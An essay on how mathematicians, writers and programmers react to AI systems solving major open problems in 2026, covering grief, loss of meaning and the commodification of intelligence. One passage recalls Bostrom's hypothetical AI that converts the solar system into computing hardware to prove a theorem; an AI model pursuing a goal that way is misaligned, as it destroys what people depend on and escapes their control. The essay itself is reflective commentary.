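# Psychological responses to advanced AI: distress, loss of meaning and the sense that intelligence has become a commodity

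## What people are reacting to, and the kinds of distress they describe

Some people whose work or self-respect rests on a mental skill are excited by AI systems that match or surpass them at it. Others report dread, grief, a loss of purpose or something like a spiritual crisis. Programmers, writers, illustrators and doctors have all described such distress, but mathematicians have left the fullest record of it, because in 2026 AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics within about six months. Psychologists, philosophers and the people affected disagree about what the distress is and whether the facts warrant it.

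In an earlier case, Chris Brockett, a veteran researcher at Microsoft, came across an AI program that could do essentially everything he had spent decades learning to do, and he went to hospital believing he was having a heart attack. He told the reporter Cade Metz, who recounts the story in *Genius Makers*, that he "saw a future where I wasn't involved". The law teacher Patrick Barry retells it in *AI anxiety is so widespread* (2026), an essay on the same worry among lawyers and officials, which he calls a feeling of seeing a future that doesn't include you. Brockett's words could express fear of losing his job or of no longer mattering, and he may not have separated the two.

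### What AI did in 2026

Five announcements set off the present wave.

- 20 May: an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had shown that a grid does well and guessed in 1946 that nothing does much better. The model found arrangements that do.
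- 8 September: OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a well-behaved flow can break down so that some tiny part of the fluid moves infinitely fast. It can.
- 6 October: OpenAI published 722 papers on open problems, which it sorted into 372 groups of results. Mathematicians call the event "The Drop" or the "Mathocalypse".
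- 20 November: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers.
- 23 November: Anthropic, and OpenAI later the same day, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP question. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities that one can work out from the same square table of numbers. A computer can find the determinant with a modest number of additions and multiplications, and the new proofs establish that no comparably short method exists for the permanent.

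In software, meanwhile, AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

Part of the shock came from the speed of the change. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had put the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year at 10%, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. (The Millennium problems, which include Navier-Stokes and Riemann, are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.) Although AI had been proving decades-old conjectures all summer, the September result still struck many people as "sudden, almost violent", in the words of Quanta Magazine's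 essay on the profession's mood, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

The price was also a shock. Solving Navier-Stokes cost several million dollars in computing, according to an estimate in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A month later, the average result in the October release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so most attempts presumably failed. Even so, somebody who had spent years on one of the solved problems could now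 see that the average solution took less than an afternoon of machine time.

People are also reacting to the form in which some of the answers came. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it within a day, but no person has read it through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

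People still had a large share in the year's results, which affects how mathematicians feel about them. Both teams that worked on fluid equations in September relied heavily on a method that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without computers. A 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI, was already circulating among colleagues when Alpöge made his announcement, and mathematicians are still working through it. But most of them can see that AI's share is growing. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, said after the May result that people would find it ever harder to compete with AI at solving problems, even if AI got no cleverer (Nan Boyi (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*). By late November the British mathematician Kit Yates had described the AI proof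 of the Riemann hypothesis as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest mental endeavour (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

### Livelihood, survival and significance

The same announcements frightened people about quite different things.

Some of the distress is about money and work. Two days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students and staff at Berkeley that the students might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". Quanta Magazine describes the audience as angry. Lawyers and civil servants in Barry's workshops also asked him whether an economy with cheap AI will have a place for them.

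Another is survival, meaning human extinction or the loss of human control over AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), long before anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent that is told to prove it and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. When the proof arrived, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams, who reports the remark, adds that the ability to prove theorems may not carry over to much outside mathematics and coding.

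Some people grieve over a loss of significance. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in September that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". A professor can feel this loss even with a secure salary and no expectation of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a clearer example because AI has made him rich. He told an interviewer that being good at writing code was part of his identity, and that he found something "a bit threatening" in systems that would do it better.

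To separate these kinds of distress, suppose someone could guarantee a worried person a good income for life and guarantee that AI would stay safely under human control. The person's fear for their livelihood or their life ought to fade. Any distress that remained would concern significance, which is the subject here.

People seldom feel a loss of significance without other kinds of distress. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark asked in a single question whether AI would eclipse the abilities that gave him his "current sense of self-worth and value on the job market". For most skilled people, a salary or a post is the main evidence that others need what they can do, so losing a job also suggests that their skills are no longer needed. Many also fear catastrophe. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*,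 wrote with wonder about the result and asked how much longer anything familiar would last. He recounted telling his wife, who wanted a water leak repaired, that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months. Aaronson's (2026) *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, written after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, opens with the remark that he does not even like alcohol much. Any count of cases of lost significance has to account for testimony like this, in which people face the end of a craft and the expected end of the known world in the same week.

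### The terms

Existential distress is suffering about the point or worth of one's life or work, rather than fear of a particular danger. A job offer would relieve a student's fear of unemployment, but it would not address Aaronson's complaint.

Researchers use "AI anxiety" as a much broader term than existential distress. It covers fear and unease about jobs, loss of control, the demand to keep learning new tools, and human significance. In *Exploring the predictive role of personal identity in trait anxiety*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe anxiety in general as a response to perceived threat or uncertainty that typically brings fear, tension and unease. Psychologists distinguish anxiety as a passing state from anxiety as a lasting disposition, or trait. A person can be very anxious about AI because their office has just changed its software, yet feel no existential distress.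 A person can also feel existential distress without AI anxiety, because grief over something already gone involves little uncertainty.

Psychologists commonly divide meaning in life into coherence (the sense that one's life makes sense), purpose, and significance (the sense that one's life matters). Three mathematicians have each described trouble with a different part.

Coherence is the perception that events fit together and that one can anticipate what comes next. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press about "some kind of out-of-body experience" in which he heard himself say that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved and tried to work out what the words meant (Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

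Purpose is having aims that direct what one does. Since his student days, Alpöge had secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and had tried to learn every tool he might recognise in the problem when the time came. After proving it, he wrote of "a loss of a principal guiding light" in a statement reproduced in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026). In the same statement he called the proof a dawn for science, so losing a purpose did not leave him in despair.

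Significance is the sense that one's life or work counts for something. Aaronson's remark about no longer being needed belongs here.

Huang and colleagues used a standard ten-item questionnaire that gives one score for the presence of meaning and another for the search for it. Neither score would show which of the three parts a person had lost.

Identity threat is an event or comparison that undermines a valued part of how people see themselves, such as being good at a craft. Amodei's remark about code is an example. In a study of 613 Chinese university students, Huang and colleagues found that those with a firmer sense of who they were had lower trait anxiety, and that identity strongly predicted it. The students completed all the questionnaires on one occasion, during the December 2022 exam season, and none were about AI. Earlier studies suggest that anxiety also unsettles identity. The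 finding is therefore consistent with the idea that identity threat causes anxiety, but doesn't establish it.

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something for its own sake. Someone who enjoys working through a theorem that others proved long ago has it, and AI does not obviously interfere with that enjoyment. But AI can take away the reward of being the first to settle a question, and most researchers want both. When Martínez-Zoroa learned that others had finished what he and Córdoba started, he was gracious to one of them and added that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves". He may have wanted to do the work, to get the credit, or some of each.

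### Five views of the distress

Many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with results that ought, on the face of it, to be cause for celebration, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, observe. Why that should be so, and whether it should be so, is where opinions part. Most fall under one of five views:

- Something irreplaceable is being lost, because being needed for discovery or creation gave some lives a worth that nothing else will supply, and grief is a fitting response.
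- The harm lies in the commodification of intelligence: thinking ability is turning into something interchangeable that buyers can get by the unit, whoever or whatever supplies it.
- The value of skilled work was always in understanding, in service to others and in play, and a machine that produces results leaves all of these within reach.
- Human worth never rested on intelligence in the first place, so the distress comes from a mistake that people were making before AI exposed it.
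- The distress is a reaction to threat, of a kind that psychologists know from other blows to people's self-image, and its intensity is no proof that anything of value has gone.

The views rest partly on values, which no survey can settle, but they also depend on four questions of fact. The first question is how common the distress is. If it is rare outside a few professions that prize being first, it may reflect the habits of those professions more than the human condition. The second question is whether using AI drains meaning from work. The third view requires that it doesn't, at least for people who can choose how they use it. The third question is whether people go on valuing skills that machines have surpassed. Machines have been beating chess players for decades, and if the players still care about their skill, the case that the loss is irreplaceable is weaker. The fourth question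 is whether institutions such as universities, employers and professional bodies can prevent the loss by changing what they reward. If they can, much of the present grief is about arrangements that people could still change. If they can't, what mathematicians felt in the autumn of 2026 is likely to reach many other people whose income and sense of self depend on being good at something.

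## The view that something irreplaceable is being lost

On 24 July 2026, at the world's largest gathering of mathematicians, Terence Tao said that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Tao wanted his listeners to ask why they do mathematics, according to *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026). The next day Kirwin Hampshire, who had barely begun a career in mathematics, published an anguished answer. Hampshire wrote that people do mathematics partly because discovery brings them into contact with something sacred, and that AI may be about to end that.

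Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, makes the fullest case that grief is the fitting response to what AI is doing. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object accurately. Fear fits a real danger, and grief fits the loss of something worth having. So a person can grieve sincerely and still be mistaken, because the thing had little value or hasn't been lost.

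### Hampshire's argument

In the week or so before the essay, AI models had refuted several long-standing conjectures. Hampshire was most troubled by the refutation of a conjecture about sending flows through a network, because it came from a very basic prompt and suggested that producing a new proof would soon be as "auraless" as ordering food for delivery. Hampshire describes a profound spiritual crisis and mentions suicide.

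Other mathematicians consoled themselves that they would still have plenty to do. Even if AI proved theorems better than people, mathematicians could still understand, explain, teach and appreciate the results, and write their own proofs for pleasure. Hampshire argues against this consolation.

1. Creating new mathematics, or even trying to, is one of the ways in which people have reached what Hampshire calls "the ineffable". The essay lists Ramanujan, Cantor and Pascal among the mathematicians who were mystics or dreamers.
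2. Learning old mathematics can feel sublime too, but the student borrows that feeling. To follow a proof is to retrace the path of the person who first found it, and so to be in conversation with someone who may be long dead.
3. If machines can supply any theorem in a hundred good versions, people will have nothing original left to discover.
4. Understanding and appreciation can't fill the gap, because they drew their feeling from discovery.
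5. Every later generation therefore loses an experience that people have had for thousands of years.

Hampshire adds that universities pay mathematicians for theorems and won't pay for the rest of their work, which would leave mathematics as an evening hobby, but treats this as a side issue. The history of science supports treating it that way. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) recounts that states began to pay for pure research only from the seventeenth century, and Fermat did his mathematics while working in the law. An amateur in the 2030s may have time for mathematics, as Fermat did, but no longer have a supply of questions that nobody else can answer on request.

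Hampshire uses the Library of Babel, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, to show what is wrong with the consolation. The library holds every possible book of a certain length, so it contains every masterpiece, lost among vast amounts of gibberish. Hampshire adds a way to find the masterpieces, which publishers then release as fast as they can. In a harsher version, a librarian reads an author's mind as soon as the author starts a story, finishes it in a million ways and publishes the best. Hampshire thinks authors would go on writing however bad things got, but that nobody should make them endure it.

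Then Hampshire imagines an author who can never write again but can still interpret books, comment on them and share a taste for them, and whose commentary people still value. Few writers would accept these terms. Hampshire thinks the mathematicians who feel consoled have accepted them without noticing, since they would become readers of a literature that others produce.

But the library differs from the ban. Nobody proposes to stop mathematicians from proving theorems, and the librarian leaves the author free to write, taking away only the chance to write something that doesn't already exist. The two cases would be equally bad only if writing in a full library were no better than not writing at all, and the essay gives little argument for that. Hampshire also says that all this might never happen, and presents the essay as an account of what the worst case would do to people.

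### Conversation, pursuit and being needed

Other mathematicians describe a similar loss without appealing to the divine. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, by Matt Baker, from September, in the week of the Navier-Stokes announcement, quotes a group-chat message from his colleague Josephine Yu. When she does research, she wrote, she feels "in conversation with many people who came before us" and part of a story that has been unfolding slowly for thousands of years. Now, she wrote, "machines talking to machines" will dominate the conversation. She understands the view that a theorem is a theorem no matter who proved it, but AI's theorems don't bring her the same awe. If her favourite band released an album of AI-generated songs, she wouldn't buy it. She also grieves for her students and her daughter, who may not get the time and space to struggle with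 mathematics as she did.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, traces the same conversation back to Archimedes, who wrote to a colleague that later discoverers would add to his theorems. "I feel like Archimedes is writing to me," Strogatz told the journalist Derek Thompson for *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026). His voice broke as he told the story. Thompson had called to find out whether the mourning was more than bruised ego. He concluded that ego, wasted years and lost status all play a part, but that mathematicians are also mourning the interruption of that conversation.

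In *Care for a little more AI?*, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin (2026) describes what mathematicians can gain from a problem they fail to solve. The problem is a conjecture in percolation theory, which studies how connected patches form in a random network. When links are rare, every patch is small; above a critical density, one patch is infinite. The conjecture says that no infinite patch exists exactly at the critical density. Duminil-Copin returned to it regularly early in his career and never proved it. But he met his main co-author in the field because both were trying to solve the same simplified version. Work on a related problem about magnets also led him and two colleagues to revive a tool from the 1980s, which was then used to solve many other problems. He calls his relationship with the conjecture a success, "measured neither in theorems, nor talks, nor prestigious prizes".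 He had hoped that a young mathematician would one day show everyone what they had missed, but by August he expected AI to get there first. After OpenAI's October release he cried in the night and woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said.

The October release also affected people with no career in mathematics. Willison reproduces a comment from the forum Hacker News by Jake Boggan, who had once moved to Budapest to study graph theory. There he began work on Barnette's conjecture, which says that on certain many-sided solids one can walk along the edges, visit every corner exactly once and finish at the start. He thought about it on and off for 24 years while working in many other fields, and enjoyed the thousands of hours he spent on it. Reading that AI had solved it made him "sad in a far-off way", like news that a former girlfriend had died suddenly. His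 account is useful because he had no post in mathematics to lose. However, for a few days the previous summer he had believed that he had solved the problem himself, so a lost hope of being first may be part of his sadness.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the loss as no longer being needed. He writes that any theorems he still proves will be only for his own or others' "enjoyment or edification". The post also expresses a great deal of fear, which he feels in the pit of his stomach when he puts his children to bed. He no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about careers, and his 13-year-old daughter joked that if she wanted to become a mathematician she had maybe two weeks left.

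By late November, Aaronson's mood was harder to classify. The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, he reported that three researchers had published a fast method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, and had credited AI with the main ideas. His wife had spent about two years on that problem. He said he was drinking wine that evening because he was "thirsty" rather than sad, and ended with a toast to life.

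Ken Ono's talk at Berkeley provoked anger more than grief. According to Quanta Magazine, Ono told the audience to "brace", and questions interrupted every slide. One student said they weren't sure what the takeaway was supposed to be. Ono was talking about whether the profession would exist, so the students' anger is better evidence of worry about livelihoods than of a sense that something sacred is being lost.

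Baker says that a solution to a Millennium problem should have felt like a triumph but felt to him like "an indescribable loss". He gives several reasons besides Yu's, including that much of the press coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and that OpenAI relied on models that nobody outside the company can use. Better conduct by companies and journalists would resolve both complaints, but it wouldn't bring back what he thinks many mathematicians really value, "the sense of illumination that comes with proving a new theorem".

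### Writers, programmers and a student

In *The breaking of the world*, the writer Yancey Strickler (2026) says he feels like a racing driver in a world of driverless cars. He thinks of himself as good at conversation and giving directions, and he feels the place for such skills shrinking. "I don't want to stop needing other people", he writes, and he doesn't want them to stop needing him. He has lost trust as well, and shares less of what he finds online because he doubts that it is real. He held back the essay itself for more than a month because he didn't want to add to the noise. He would give up AI to return to how things were.

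A writer for the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge found Hampshire's library unbearable. If literature were going through what mathematics is going through, the writer says, "I might stop writing altogether and then stop getting out of bed." For this writer, the loss would be one of authorship. Hampshire guesses that the author keeps writing whatever happens, so people who share the grief disagree about what it would lead them to do.

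In *Elegy for What's Left of the Normal*, Jo Jiao (2026), a student in Chicago, mourns the loss of slow, patient learning. On a class visit to a museum, Jiao met an archaeologist who had deciphered embalming recipes from the outsides of ancient jars, a skill that Jiao imagined had taken years to master. Jiao wondered what beauty there could be "in almost knowing" if a machine could work out in one step what would take a person a lifetime. The worry is partly about Jiao's own habits. Jiao used to work through old seminar notes at a blackboard but now mostly learns from Claude, and feels a little guilty about it.

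Programmers use the same vocabulary. Web developer Brad Frost talked about grief and AI in *From GeoCities to GPT*, a September 2026 episode of the podcast Whiskey Web and Whatnot. Simon Willison, also a programmer, calls the mood "Deep Blue", after the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and sees a "collective burst" of it among mathematicians. Dario Amodei has said that being good at code was part of his identity, which also ties the loss to mastery.

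These losses have different causes. Strickler stops being needed only if the people around him turn to software instead, so that loss depends on their choices as much as on the software. Jiao's archaeologist could keep her knowledge for life, but a machine that reads the jars faster might make students less willing to spend years acquiring it. Only the loss of authorship follows directly from what a machine can produce, and it is the closest to what Hampshire fears for mathematicians.

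### Excitement alongside grief

Many people who work with these systems don't report grief at all, or report it mixed with delight. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, learned in early March that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him writing "What a joy it is" to learn that his conjecture had a nice solution. Boggan's reaction was almost the reverse, but he had spent 24 years on his problem. Knuth's reputation has also been secure for half a century, and such results were still rare in March.

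The pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026) wrote *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* to record how confusing the moment was before hindsight made it seem clearer. To dynomight, language models felt like toys in 2024, like "interesting toys" in the summer of 2025, and like "holy god" by early 2026. Although AI can do some tasks in minutes that used to take hours, dynomight estimates the gain in productivity at only about 50%. Writing, reorganising and thinking of theorems worth proving all take time, and AI is still bad at some of these. Three weeks after OpenAI's October release, dynomight insisted that people were not yet obsolete in mathematics.

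In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen is in awe and looks forward to learning the answers to problems he has thought about for years. A few lines later, he asks what happens when AI has answered the handful of favourite problems that have occupied him for 15 years. Strogatz says that he is discombobulated on some days and exhilarated on others, and Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, describes the mood of the field in early December as a mix of fascination and unease. Excitement about the results is compatible with the view that something is being lost, since a person can welcome an answer and miss the search. Knuth's unreserved happiness is harder to reconcile with that view, because he was in the middle of a search when it ended.

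### Discovery or being first

Critics suspect that people who mourn this loss miss their status. Strogatz told Thompson that people deride mathematicians as members of a guild who should accept what other trades have had to accept. The suspicion depends on a distinction between discovery, which is working something out for oneself, and priority, which is being the first to do so. A schoolgirl who finds her own proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers has made a discovery, even though Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago. AI doesn't prevent discoveries like hers. If they contain everything that matters, the mourners have lost little besides the chance to be first.

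Some mathematicians say they value understanding something even when others already know it. In a post three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, the mathematical physicist John Baez (2026), who has never tried to prove famous conjectures, wrote that he often has thoughts that are new to the world, and more often rediscovers what others already know. "I'm happy with both", he wrote, because either way the world makes more sense.

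In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, describes enjoying the discovery of an idea that turns out to be already known, but feeling "an additional happiness" when it seems to be new. That happiness comes from the thought of adding, however modestly, to what people know. It is different from wanting credit, because an anonymous contributor could feel it, and so could someone whose result nobody ever noticed.

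Hampshire also tells readers to forget about "attribution" and think about the experience. But mathematicians have long rewarded priority, and some of them now regret it. Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, writes in *Slow Maths* (2026) that she had the ideal job and belonged to a collective adventure that she "believed would never end". She says the damage began before AI. Mathematicians made heroes of colleagues for technical prowess and numbers of publications, gave ever larger prizes to a few people, and looked on, amused or flattered, at the launch of the Millennium prizes. On her account, some of what AI is destroying is a competition that was already harming the field.

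Sadhukhan's additional happiness is the best evidence that newness has a value apart from status, although the amount varies from person to person. Hampshire would answer that rediscovery is a weaker pleasure because it depends on an original discoverer. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Euclid and Archimedes did make their discoveries, and no future machine can change that. Mathematicians already have more human mathematics than anyone could learn in a lifetime, and a student in 2100 could converse with its makers just as Yu does. The student might have few or no new human results to add, which would be a serious loss, but Hampshire's image of a channel "being sealed for eternity" overstates it.

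### Whether a machine's ability spoils the experience

Suppose that a mathematician proves a theorem in 2027, after months of work, and learns a year later that an unreleased model had proved it in 2026. The news can't undo her moment of illumination, but she loses the belief that she had added something. So she can have that moment even if a machine could have done the work, but the satisfaction of contributing seems to require that no machine had already done it.

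Knowing about the machine in advance is more harmful. *A Letter From 2029*, written in the voice of a mathematician three years ahead, describes the harm as a change in what difficulty means. Throughout the mathematician's career, a problem's resistance had shown that it was deep and that the field lacked the tools for it. Once a machine can solve the problem quickly, being stuck may show only that one person is stuck. Hampshire's essay would be stronger if it included this point, which explains how a machine could change how it feels to do the work even if nobody ever asks the machine.

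Duminil-Copin's story, though, concerns problems that machines have solved. The percolation conjecture brought people together because it was open to all of them. Baker quotes Tao making a similar point, that people pose most problems in pure mathematics less for the answers than because human attempts at them tend to develop the field. If an AI system settles the question early and nobody can follow how, the attempts stop and the field loses what they would have produced. Tao also warned in September, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it. Companies and other users decide whether to launch such efforts, and they could choose not to.

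In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Christina Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of open problems, with Claude's help, to count the famous ones solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved each year, none with AI. In 2026, 13 were solved, all with AI. Still, Baker said in September that his notebooks held dozens of problems that the public models couldn't solve, and he expected to be able to invent harder ones as those fell. The third step of Hampshire's argument depends on whether people can keep inventing questions that machines don't answer within the hour, which remains uncertain.

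AI has also opened mathematics to some outsiders. Thompson describes Shanmu Jin, a Chinese medical resident who used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professional mathematicians had failed to prove or disprove for decades. Hampshire would presumably say that prompting is not discovery. That may well be true of a single prompt, but it is too hasty a judgment when a person chooses the question, steers the attempts and understands the result.

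### What the view must show

The view is right only if two things are true. First, making new discoveries must have had value apart from salary, status and understanding. Sadhukhan's testimony supports this, while Baez's suggests that many people could do without making discoveries. Collas (2026) rejects it outright, arguing that the anxiety is legitimate but "attached to the wrong loss", because theorems and proofs were only ever a residue of the real product, human understanding. Second, machines must make nearly all new discoveries and continue to do so. If they make most of them but leave some areas to people, original discovery becomes rarer. It was already rare for most people, who never proved a new theorem and didn't feel the lack.

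The claim that the loss is irreplaceable needs the most evidence, because it is about the rest of the mourners' lives. Hampshire wrote only days after the blow and could hardly supply that evidence. Jiao, who is also in mourning, compares the feeling to missing a friendship before moving abroad, and expects to have stopped mourning within ten years whatever happens. If most of the mourners turn out like Jiao, they would not have lost something irreplaceable, though their grief may still have been fitting, because they did lose something good.

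## The view that the harm is intelligence becoming a commodity

Some people can accept that a machine reasons well, but are disturbed that any buyer can now get reasoning by the unit, which makes people who earn a living by reasoning easy to replace. Kirwin Hampshire, by contrast, would grieve over AI mathematics even if it were free and nobody lost a job.

### What a commodity is

A commodity is a good whose units buyers treat as interchangeable, and to commodify something is to make buyers treat it more that way. A bakery that orders ten tonnes of wheat of a given grade pays the going price and doesn't ask who grew it. No farmer can charge much more than the others, so margins are thin and a good reputation earns little. Portraits are different, because the buyer wants one by a particular painter.

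Karl Marx applied the idea to work. In *Capital Volume One*, he separates work itself from "labour-power", the capacity to work, and argues that workers sell this capacity for a day or a week at a time. He had earlier compared labour-power with sugar, except that buyers measure sugar with scales and labour-power with a clock. The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought this market depended on a fiction. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he wrote that it put human beings up for sale "under the name of labor", as if they had been produced to be sold. According to The Conversation's *The Great Transformation by Karl Polanyi is a classic critique of capitalism* (2024), Polanyi saw treating labour and land as "fictitious commodities" as the decisive step in splitting economic life from the rest of society.

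AI changes the complaint, because companies really do produce machine intelligence in order to sell it. Marx's worker at least sold his own labour power, but a translator or programmer today may have no part in the sale, because the employer buys the ability from an AI company.

Some writers answer that workers do have a part in it, as unpaid suppliers. Timcke's *The Enclosure of the Mind* makes a Marxian argument that AI lets firms separate knowledge from the people who hold it and turn it into infrastructure whose owners charge rent. The newsletter essay *commodify your intelligence*, which draws on the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács, describes workers' experience of this as selling parts of their consciousness to survive and no longer owning the thoughts they have at work.

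### Intelligence on a meter

Much of the talk about intelligence as a commodity comes from the people who sell it. On 11 March 2026, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock in Washington, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the business of every company like his would look like "selling tokens" (transcript in Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). Tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write, and companies bill their customers by them. Altman foresaw a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and people buy it from OpenAI "on a meter". He wanted to "flood the market" with it. Otherwise, he said, the price would rise and intelligence would go to the rich, or society would have to ration it by central planning.

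Altman had also said that intelligence should become "too cheap to meter", a phrase he borrowed from the energy industry while admitting that it hadn't quite worked out there. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, imagined someone unable to pay an intelligence bill. The philosopher who writes the blog footnotes2plato urged readers, in *Artificial Intelligence as Cognitive Enclosure*, to reject "the reduction of human minds to a manufacturable commodity". That essay closes with passages from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI.

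Altman said that capitalism has depended on a rough balance of power between labour and capital, and that the balance changes if it becomes hard "to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, highlighted his admission that nobody knows what to do about this. Altman also described entrepreneurs in India who were trying to build a "zero person" start-up. He said he was not pessimistic about jobs in the long term, although he expected a "painful adjustment" over the next few years.

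Since then he has put more weight on what people will still do. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and that people would keep the job of deciding what is worth doing. In October, in Cheeky Pint's interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), he conceded that his industry had explained poorly why the risks were worth taking. He said many people hear a forecast in which they will have no job and no control over their future.

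### Mond's argument

*Commodified Intelligence* (Mond, 2026) is the most forceful recent statement of this view. A blogger who signs as Mond published it on 25 September 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem. Mond calls the essay a sketch and dismisses readers who still say that AI can't really think. In Mond's view, anyone with enough capital and a way to check the answers can now get complex problems solved.

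Mond's essay starts with what makes dead-end jobs miserable, quoting the blog Hotel Concierge. The blog blames pointlessness more than indignity, because nobody cares if a worker does the job brilliantly and the employer simply replaces one who does it badly. Mond thinks office work is more bearable because the people who do it are harder to replace. They can see their work as part of a story and believe that it matters. AI makes them easy to replace too, and Mond expects the value of human intellectual labour to fall towards the minimum wage or below.

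Mond says that a web developer who does better work than Claude still has little protection, because the company can cut half the jobs and hire cheaper people to work alongside the AI, as long as margins stay positive. Mond allows that some people have good reason to keep writing their own code, either because they care about the activity and want to keep the skill, or because their vision for the product is so strong that handing over control would spoil it. But Mond expects the second reason to become harder to defend as AI improves, and doubts that the average programmer works on anything that needs such a vision.

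Mond also suggests that democratic societies flourish partly because specialised human labour is materially valuable, which gives workers some leverage. If money can buy problem-solving directly, people with no productive work to offer lose their most important leverage, and "capital owes you nothing". The best outcome Mond can imagine is a universal basic income tied to a share of the world's computing power. That could pay the rent, but recipients would have no labour to withhold if somebody decided to cut the income. They might also miss being people whom others had to take into account, a form of existential distress that money would not relieve.

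### From a falling price to a falling sense of worth

Mond doesn't spell out how a change in a market reaches a person's view of themselves. The argument needs four steps:

1. Buyers can purchase an ability for which they used to hire a person.
2. The price of the ability falls.
3. The pay and status of people who have the ability fall too.
4. Those people come to think less of themselves.

Any of these can fail to happen. What buyers can purchase may differ from what a skilled person offers. Rao, in *Commodity Intelligence*, compares language models to index funds, which track a whole market, and thinks even this comparison understates how uniform the models are. He was trying to design an AI with strong opinions and a personality modelled on his own, and found too much "commodity intelligence" in the result. People with a distinct point of view may therefore still have something to sell,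 although Mond would say that most jobs don't call for a distinct point of view. Buyers can also want a person for reasons other than skill. Altman told the BlackRock audience that an organisation still needs a person to stand behind its decisions.

The price of AI is falling quickly, according to the people who set it. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's claim that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At the BlackRock event, Altman said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in roughly 16 months. A tenfold fall each year would have cut it only about 20-fold in that time. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected the cost of intelligence to end up close to the cost of electricity. A shortage of chips or power, or a supplier without competitors, could stop the fall. Either would protect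 the pay of people who compete with AI, but it would also limit AI to those who could afford it, which is close to what Mond fears.

Pay depends on whether AI replaces workers or helps them. A tool that does half of a job can make the other half more valuable if customers then want much more of the result. Status can also move from one group to another without disappearing. *practicing my handwriting in 1439*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Western world has given "ideas people" higher status for centuries and that AI may reverse this. It forecasts that within 20 years a skilled carpenter might have better prospects than an articulate lawyer.

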